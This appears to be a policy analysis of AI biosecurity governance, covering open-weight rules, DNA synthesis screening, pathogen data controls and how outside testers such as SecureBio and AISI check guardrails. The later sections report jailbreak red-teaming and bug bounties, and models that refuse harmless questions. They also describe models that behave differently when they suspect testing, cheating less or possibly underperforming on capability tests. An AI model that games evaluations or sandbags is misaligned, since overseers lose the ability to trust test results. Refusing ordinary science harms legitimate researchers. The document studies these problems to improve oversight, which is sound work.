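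Lehane writes that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and that they can help with cybersecurity. He would apply safety requirements to the few laboratories with the most capable systems and exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier. OpenAI has also signed a public letter supporting open weights.

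A rule can restrict open-weight models without mentioning them. If a law required developers to screen requests for as long as anyone used their models, no developer it covered could release an open-weight model. Exempting open-weight models would be just as bad, because a developer could escape the duty by publishing a model's weights.

A better rule would set the same limit for every covered model on the risk that remains after safeguards. Developers that keep a model on their own servers could count their filters towards meeting the limit. Those planning to publish the parameters would have to meet it without filters, and to test the model with the kinds of changes a determined user might make. The rule would stop the release of some open models, but only those whose capabilities put them over the limit.

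A national rule on releases would mainly provide extra time. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones, and Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A delay of some months is still useful if vaccine makers and DNA suppliers use it to prepare.

### Why rules for large developers miss biology tools

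Biological design tools are usually open-weight, so the same problems apply to them. They are also much smaller than general-purpose models. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units of data that a model reads. For the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained, this gives:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

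The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ is more than 17,000 times as high, and the European one more than 1,700 times. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover many general-purpose models that nobody worries about.

Refusal training does not help either. Chan and colleagues point out that a biological model cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request. Controls outside the model therefore have to provide most of the protection.

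Many of these tools come from university laboratories, which may consist of a professor, some students and a grant for a particular piece of research. Such a laboratory earns nothing from its users, so it has no money for a team to check who they are, respond to regulators or investigate misuse years after the students have left. A duty written for OpenAI would probably lead the laboratory to ignore it or stop publishing its tools.

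According to the Congressional Research Service, a July 2026 White House policy restricts some dangerous experiments, including ones that follow from computer designs. But it does not prohibit purely computational research, such as building a model that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test the leading design tools itself, including non-commercial ones. This suits small laboratories because the government would do the expensive testing. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, to limit access to each tool according to its risk. A laboratory would then need funding to run its riskiest tools on a server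 instead of publishing them.

### Controlling the most sensitive data

Another approach is to control the data before anyone trains a model on them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
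| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Only for people with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Only for approved uses, with a secure research environment |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening beforehand, with the strictest security |

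In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way, though such systems have not yet supported large AI training runs.

Tiered access could make data removal last longer, because retraining a filtered model is cheap only for someone who has the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore think that good data controls would make it safer to release some models openly. But their rules would cover only newly created data, and the viral proteins in Maiwald and colleagues' study came from an existing database. The controls would do most to limit future tools trained on new laboratory measurements, and only if such measurements are necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use only a virus's genetic sequence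 to predict how well it will thrive, and that the access levels would need revision if models can generalise well from sequence data.

Restricting access to pathogen data would delay honest scientists. The U.S. National Institutes of Health already restricts access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to consider a request. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Congress would also fund a secure computing platform so that small laboratories could comply. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with federal grants.

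Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. Vaccine designers would need data on it urgently, so the exception would have to take effect within days. An automatic trigger would probably work better than a committee decision.

### Checking DNA orders instead

Some biosecurity specialists would place the main duty on the suppliers who turn digital designs into physical material. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls synthetic DNA and RNA an "outstanding" point of control. A supplier can check an order without knowing which model, if any, produced the design, and ordinary customers should hardly notice the checks.

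Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders appeals to people who disagree about AI. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the full text of the June letter to Congress that FAI organised with the Institute for Progress. The signatories include the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; executives of the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies; and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*. They called the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

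The signatories want the rule to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as suppliers. Suppliers would also keep records so investigators could trace a threat that passed the first check.

AI companies have an interest in a duty that falls on another industry, so the DNA companies' signatures are more persuasive. The DNA companies have an interest too, because many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that do not.

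Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would make sellers screen orders and customers, with exemptions for clearly harmless material. Congress had not passed a screening law by mid-November.

### The federal policy and California's law

The White House policy of 5 November 2026 relies on federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027. Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA in a laboratory may run only jobs authorised by an approved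 screening system, apart from limited offline use.

Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the screening systems. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

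The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, gives scientists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy but found some key terms vague, and he expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories could still be misused.

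California's AB 1864 covers private buyers as well. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists it among the bills that Newsom signed into law on 30 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California must follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest that they do. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each day of violation.

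The law specifies the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after Newsom signed the law. Legislators had some warning, because an executive order of May 2025 had already required agencies to revise or replace that version (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). California now applies an older and weaker standard to a wider group of buyers, and its legislators will probably have to amend the law to use the new one.

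A further problem is that customers can order DNA from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread because foreign companies want to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives.

### Why screening cannot replace developers' duties

Screening would leave gaps even if it met Monrad and colleagues' goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers only to suppliers that screen, barely meeting both goals would mean that about 72% of all suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) could catch a dangerous order.

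AI may also make screening harder. The Congressional Research Service cites a NIST warning that current screening tools might not detect new AI-designed sequences of concern. CSIS expects systems that compare orders with lists of known threats to miss more AI-generated agents over time, and recommends adding AI to the screening. Developers of design tools could help by giving screeners early access to new models. Suppliers would then depend partly on developers, which weakens the argument that screening makes developers' duties unnecessary.

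Some routes to a biological weapon also bypass DNA suppliers. Gronvall calls screening one tool among many, since scientists can alter DNA without ordering it, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. A general-purpose model can also help with planning and laboratory work that don't involve ordering DNA. A developer that controls access to its model can refuse that help, so it should still have a duty to prevent misuse even if every supplier screens orders. Screening matters more for open-weight models and most biological design tools because few other controls work after release.

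DNA screening also does almost nothing against chemical weapons, because making a toxic chemical does not ordinarily require synthetic DNA. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would not solve this, since they centre on listed substances and a model might generate a toxic molecule that is not listed. A country that relied on DNA screening instead of placing duties on developers would therefore need a separate plan for chemical weapons.

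## How outsiders test guardrails

Even when a developer controls access to its model, outsiders have little reason to rely on its promise that the guardrails stop dangerous requests until someone independent has checked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and SecureBio, among others, now test frontier models, often before release.

### The claim and the access

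An assessment needs a claim that a test could prove false, and "our model is safe" is too vague for that. A developer might instead claim that its guardrails stop a person with an undergraduate science degree from getting detailed help with a known biological weapon, even after a week of trying. Testers then know whom to imitate, what counts as a failure and how long to keep going. But a developer could still choose a modest claim that it is sure to meet. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors verify a developer's claims and also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

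Testers also need versions of the model that aren't public. Testing the public version shows what an ordinary user would get, but not which guardrail stopped a request or what the model could do without guardrails. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member companies assess a model's capabilities first and then its guardrails, and it thinks outsiders can help with both stages.

CAISI's agreements with developers are mainly suited to testing capabilities. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to submit models with few or no guardrails before release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. Developers take part voluntarily. A task force from several federal agencies examines risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. When CAISI's parent agency announced the arrangement, the task force had not disclosed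 which tests it would use, so outsiders could not judge how thorough they would be.

### One model in four versions

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment from start to finish. OpenAI gave access on 26 October 2026 to SecureBio, which sent preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose the methods.

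The most important result came from SecureBio's test of whether versions of the model with different guardrails would help get dangerous sequences past the software that screens DNA orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | What it tells the testers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No biological guardrails | What the model can do | 0% |
| Filters off, as first supplied | Whether the model refuses without help from the filters | 2.1% |
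| Filters off, after OpenAI's repair | Whether the repair worked | 100% |
| All guardrails on | What a member of the public would get | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests even with their filters off, so the 2.1% refusal rate was a surprise. Someone who tested only the public version would have seen perfect results and missed that one of its two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, was almost absent. That layer matters because an attacker might get past the filters, and because developers switch filters off for some trusted users.

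### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails scored 69.8% on the same task. With its filters off, the model scored about 61% on the full VCT, SecureBio's virology test, on which experts average 21.6%. The model has the dangerous knowledge, but on this task its guardrails kept the public version from revealing it. A regulator who looked only at the public version's refusals would therefore conclude that the model was safe, while one who looked only at capabilities would conclude that it was dangerous.

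A small model that knows almost no virology might answer every question put to it. It would fail any guardrail test, but releasing it would do little harm. The danger would come if its developer trained a more capable successor and kept the same guardrails.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability, as they do in the Bio Capabilities Index. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned off the filters, but the model still refused so many tasks involving protein design tools that too few answers remained to support a firm conclusion. The cleanest solution is to test a version trained not to refuse.

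In the same assessment, GPT-5.5 also sometimes declined a task but then gave part of the solution. A test that looked for apologetic phrases would count these answers as successful refusals, so testers have to judge whether an answer contains the help the user wanted.

### BioTIER, a test of refusals

SecureBio designed *BioTIER* to measure how often a model answers dangerous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 questions by hand. Of these, 249 seek information that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. A model should refuse all 398 when a member of the public asks, though SecureBio would let verified scientists get answers to the research questions. The model should answer the remaining 144 questions, which are harmless, though many touch on sensitive subjects.

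SecureBio asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. Three other AI models decided by majority vote whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, and a useful answer with a warning attached did not count as a refusal. Individual models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions, and most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on dangerous questions but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. The harmless questions it didn't answer were mostly close to a dangerous topic.

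Stricter guardrails did not always block more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of BioTIER's dangerous questions from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. This is more encouraging than the result of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, in which the systems that refused more threats also refused more routine research. The results probably differ because *BioSecBench-Refusal* hides its threats inside realistic research tasks, whereas BioTIER's questions are mostly more direct, which makes the dangerous ones easier to recognise.

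Developers have begun to report their own scores. Reflection AI found that its open-weight model Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous questions, the second-highest rate among the 13 models it compared. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's study had refused 47.1%. Beam's score applies only to the unaltered model.

A high BioTIER score is best understood as a minimum requirement. The test uses single questions, with no follow-up or sustained attempt to break the guardrails, and the graders do not check whether answers are accurate. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes SecureBio's plans to add tests of jailbreaks, questions in other languages, and chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. For now, BioTIER provides little evidence about whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon.

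The results also show that one company's guardrails can achieve little alone. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions at least some of the time, so someone refused by one model may try another. The second model's answers might be worse, since the most permissive models tend to be older or smaller, but SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

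### Paying people to attack

Testers have to attack guardrails to find out whether they withstand someone trying to defeat them. AISI does this with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, including their abilities in chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

One useful measure of a guardrail's strength is how long red-teamers take to break it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time that red-teamers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. Several hours is a real obstacle for a curious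 amateur, but a small one for a group that is prepared to spend months on a weapon and has people as skilled as AISI's.

Companies also offer rewards, or bug bounties, to outsiders who find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several jailbreaks. A month later, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same terms for GPT-5. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions, mentioned only biology in its terms, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

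In July 2026 OpenAI turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

A successful attack shows the developer a specific weakness to repair, but an unclaimed reward is much harder to interpret. It could mean that the guardrails are strong, that few skilled people applied, or that skilled people had better-paid work. The non-disclosure agreement also makes it difficult for the public to learn which is true. OpenAI could make this clearer by publishing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded, none of which would help an attacker.

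The focus on universal jailbreaks leaves another gap, because a real attacker may need only one answer, or may use a different approach for each question. The 2025 terms partly covered this with the $10,000 prize. Universal jailbreaks still deserve the largest reward, since one could save an attacker most of the work and would be easy to share.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests and the guardrails stop every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If each request has the same chance p of getting through, and the requests are independent of one another, the chance that none of n requests gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

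(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a guardrail doesn't fail in any of 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, if people sent 10,000 similar requests in a year, as many as 100 might get through. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

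This calculation works well for harmless questions. Scientists don't choose their words to set off a filter, so a large and varied sample of their questions is a fair guide to the next thousand. An attacker's requests differ in two important ways.

The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of. A guardrail might stop all 300 test requests and still fail every time on a kind of request that nobody included. In BioTIER, the four models that refused the most dangerous questions did so about 95% of the time overall, but a single topic, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for 42% to 45% of their failures. Some of these models answered up to 83% of the questions on that topic.

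Attackers learn from earlier requests, so their attempts are not independent. They change their approach after a failure, and an approach that has worked once will probably work again. In Anthropic's week-long public contest in 2025, all four successful participants succeeded in the last two days. Even without learning, someone who made 100 independent attempts against a guardrail with a 1% failure rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and learning raises that chance.

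Testers' trials may not be independent of one another either. Three hundred rewordings of one request may amount to little more than a single trial. BioTIER runs each question ten times, so its 3,980 answers to dangerous questions cover only 398 different questions. The repetitions measure how consistent a model is but don't widen the range of topics.

A failure rate from a fixed set of questions is useful for comparing two versions of a guardrail or noticing that one has stopped working. The effort needed to break a guardrail, which AISI measured in hours, better indicates how well it protects against a determined person.

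### From effort to an estimate of risk

After testing a model, testers often describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. SecureBio spent a week testing GPT-5.5, including about 22 hours of conversation by three experienced biologists, but reported that it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks. Given that uncertainty and the model's strong scientific reasoning, SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a serious concern. This is honest and reasonable, but a regulator can't tell from it how large the risk is.

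A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires red-teamers to estimate how much effort it takes to evade its guardrails. The developer enters that estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage misuse. This produces a risk estimate that the developer can compare with a limit and update while the system is in use.

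A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose 200 people a year would try to use an AI model to help with a biological attack. Red-teamers need 40 hours to get past the guardrails, and the developer estimates that only 5% of the 200 would persist that long. For those who do, the model's help raises the chance of a successful attack by one in 10,000. The expected number of additional attacks each year is:

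200 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.001

This is one additional attack every thousand years. Without guardrails, all 200 people would get the model's help, and the figure would be 0.02 additional attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If a successful attack killed 10,000 people on average, the guardrails would reduce expected deaths from 200 a year to 10. A regulator could then ask whether 10 is acceptable and what it would cost to reduce it further.

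Each of these numbers depends on an assumption that could be wrong:

- The red-teamers are at least as good at breaking guardrails as the people who would attempt an attack.
- The questions they try to get answered are the ones a real attacker would need.
- Most would-be attackers give up when the work becomes tedious, which is plausible for impulsive people and doubtful for committed ones.
- The guardrails work for every user as they did in the test. Anthropic's filters did not, since they were off for some of its contractors.
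- Nobody publishes a working jailbreak. If someone did, nearly all 200 people could use it, and the risk would return to one attack in 50 years until the developer repaired the weakness.

The weakest inputs to the estimate are how many people would try and how much help they would get. Even the largest laboratory trial left the size of that help very uncertain, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It should therefore come with a range, and a developer shouldn't use the most favourable end of that range to justify a release.

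Even so, the method improves on a list of test scores. It shows which assumption matters most and makes disagreements more specific. A critic who thinks 2,000 people would try, rather than 200, can see that the risk becomes ten times as large. The method also gives the developer a reason to keep watching for published jailbreaks, since finding one immediately changes the risk estimate.

### Reporting and testing again

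A test report should let readers judge how far to trust the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can assess a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. For a guardrail test, this would include disclosing the model version, which guardrails were on, how much time the testers had and anything they left out. Dangerous questions and successful attacks have to stay confidential, which limits how far outsiders can repeat the work.

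When testers find a weakness, they should test again after the developer fixes it. SecureBio did so with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the fix worked on the same task. A thorough retest would also include new requests, because a developer might fix only the examples in the report, and harmless requests, because a hurried fix might block ordinary science.

Test results can become outdated even if nobody reports a weakness. In July 2026 SecureBio repeated BioTIER on four leading models that were already in public use and that it had tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more dangerous questions than before, but GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and that of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same, at about 95%. A certificate issued in May would have been misleading for the other three models by July.

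Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated checks, and would conduct a new review after any major release or serious incident. Automated checks of refusals, at least, should be affordable, since a question set such as BioTIER's can be run without human graders.

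### No standard, little time and a scope set by the developer

Two testers can reach different conclusions about the same guardrails because they count refusals differently or use different settings. Settings also differed within SecureBio's own tests. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous questions than GPT-5.4 had, but only GPT-5.4's score included the effect of its filters, so the comparison doesn't show which model was safer in use.

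Several bodies are working on common rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published a best-practice document for outside evaluators. SecureBio checks its assessments against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing from the AI Evaluator Forum. These efforts mostly concern how to test and report, and they don't settle how strong a guardrail must be. Even on testing and reporting, a discussion published by AISI left open what evaluators should prioritise and how flexible their report templates should be.

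If developers know the questions in a standard test, they could train a model to refuse those questions without making it safer on others. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that uses blind datasets to avoid this kind of problem when testing AI models generally. SecureBio gives developers access to BioTIER on request so that they can improve their models before release. It would be sensible to keep a separate set of questions that only outside testers use.

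Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5, and it had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it had to deliver preliminary findings that could influence the launch. A week may be enough to run automated tests, but red-teamers who need several hours for one jailbreak can try only a few approaches to each type of request. A law or contract could guarantee a minimum testing period that restarts if the developer makes a major change. Developers would object that this delays releases, which would be a fair objection for a small update. Testing could also begin on earlier versions during training and continue after release, so that testers spend the final weeks before launch mainly checking what has changed.

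The developer usually decides what outsiders may test. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A company might allow tests of its chatbot but not its coding tool, or of biology but not chemistry. Each report would be accurate, but the public could still get a false impression of the company's guardrails as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, and auditors who choose their own measures and can widen the scope when they find a problem. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a limited check from a deep one. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

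No general rule requires developers to act on what testers find. OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra voluntarily. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses, and offer legal protection to developers that undergo testing and fix the risks found. The testing requirement would affect only developers that want government business, a group that includes most large American developers but few foreign developers of open-weight models.

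### Models that suspect a test

A test doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of testing. The model might refuse a dangerous request from an evaluator but answer the same request from a customer. It might also perform below its ability on a capability test.

If that happens, developers have to rely more on monitoring the model in use, which is also becoming harder. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

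Some evidence suggests that models act differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic inferred this from the model's internal calculations. cheema objects that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct for it.

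A small experiment shows how to measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a few days and used a single task unrelated to biology, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the difference is large.

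Testers could run the same comparison on refusals by putting matched dangerous requests to a model, some in an obvious test and some in conversations that resemble ordinary use, and reporting the difference in refusal rates. If the model refused 95% of the requests in the obvious test and 70% in the realistic conversations, 70% would be the better estimate of how often it refuses such requests from customers. Developers could help by supplying examples from actual use, with personal details removed.

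The problem of models behaving differently under test is probably smaller for separate filters, which score text rather than plan a response to it. A developer whose model has this problem could therefore still show that its filters work, but only if testers have examined them separately. This does not help with an open-weight model that runs without filters.

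## The bodies that test

A test makes the public safer only if developers submit their models to it and someone can act on a bad result. Both depend on who does the testing. The tester could be a government institute, a private verifier with a government licence, an auditor on a public register, or a body that AI companies run together.

| Design | Mandate | Legal power | Funding | Staff | After a bad result |
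|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (Britain, United States) | Study and test frontier models | None; developers submit models voluntarily | Public money | Government researchers, with help from other agencies | It can warn the developer, brief officials or publish |
| Licensed verifier (FRONTIER Act, not yet law) | Judge whether the largest developers' plans and guardrails are adequate | The developer must hire one and give it access | Fees from developers | Its own experts and specialist subcontractors | The developer must reply and file the findings with the government |
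| Registered auditor (California, from 2029) | Check the controls that companies need to comply with state law | None over companies that do not hire one | Fees from the companies it audits | A team with the expertise each audit needs | It reports to the company |
| Industry consortium | Whatever its members agree | Only what members accept by contract | Members' dues | Company staff and outside hires | Members could demand repairs or expel the company |

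### Government institutes

Britain set up AISI in 2023 as a research body inside its science ministry, not as a regulator. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the U.S. Commerce Department. Both depend on developers to submit models voluntarily, and neither can stop a release.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute now also runs CAISSI.

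In the United States, CAISI extended its pre-release testing agreements from two developers to five in May 2026. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

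Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework has replaced the May agreements or added to them. It may not cover biology or chemistry, since *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking abilities. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor that pact.

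CAISSI has moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would work under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

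Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The critics' worry seems more serious for now, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

CAISSI cannot issue orders, so it has to rely on persuasion and publicity, and it has given up much of the publicity. It still writes guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI.) Private verifiers could use such guidance even if CAISSI tested few models itself.

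### Who could get a federal licence

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would give private verifiers the legal basis that the institutes lack. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess it continuously. The assessment would cover both the models the company releases and those only its staff use.

Developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licenses one with capacity to take on the work, or 90 days after the developer becomes large enough to be covered, whichever is later.

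An applicant for a licence would submit a plan that covers:

- the benchmarks, measures and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date
- how it will recommend repairs and check whether the developer has made them
- the qualifications of its staff, and any subcontractors it will use

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to find that "every element" of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk.

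This condition is very demanding if the Under Secretary reads it literally, because a verifier can find a weak guardrail but cannot make the developer fix it. A strict official, or one who disliked the law, might license nobody, and the duty to hire a verifier would then never begin. Congress could prevent this by setting a date after which CAISSI would do the assessments if no IVO had a licence, although the centre would need a much larger budget. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

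The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence or breached its duties under section 5. An IVO would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

The most important ground for revoking an IVO's licence is that a model it verified fails to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses even when the client would prefer a clean report.

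The same rule could punish honest mistakes, because competent assessors can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. A cautious IVO might protect itself by recommending every guardrail it can think of, including ones that block ordinary biology. Some qualified groups might not apply for a licence. It would be better to revoke a licence when the IVO's work was careless, not simply because a later assessor disagreed with its conclusion.

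### An assessment from report to filing

Suppose Congress passes the bill, and an IVO finds that a company's biology filters do not run on conversations with its contractors. If the IVO reports this on 1 March 2029, the deadlines would be:

| Date | Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 15 March | 14 | The company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation |
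| 22 March | 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate, within seven days of the reply |
| 31 March | 30 | The company files its response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
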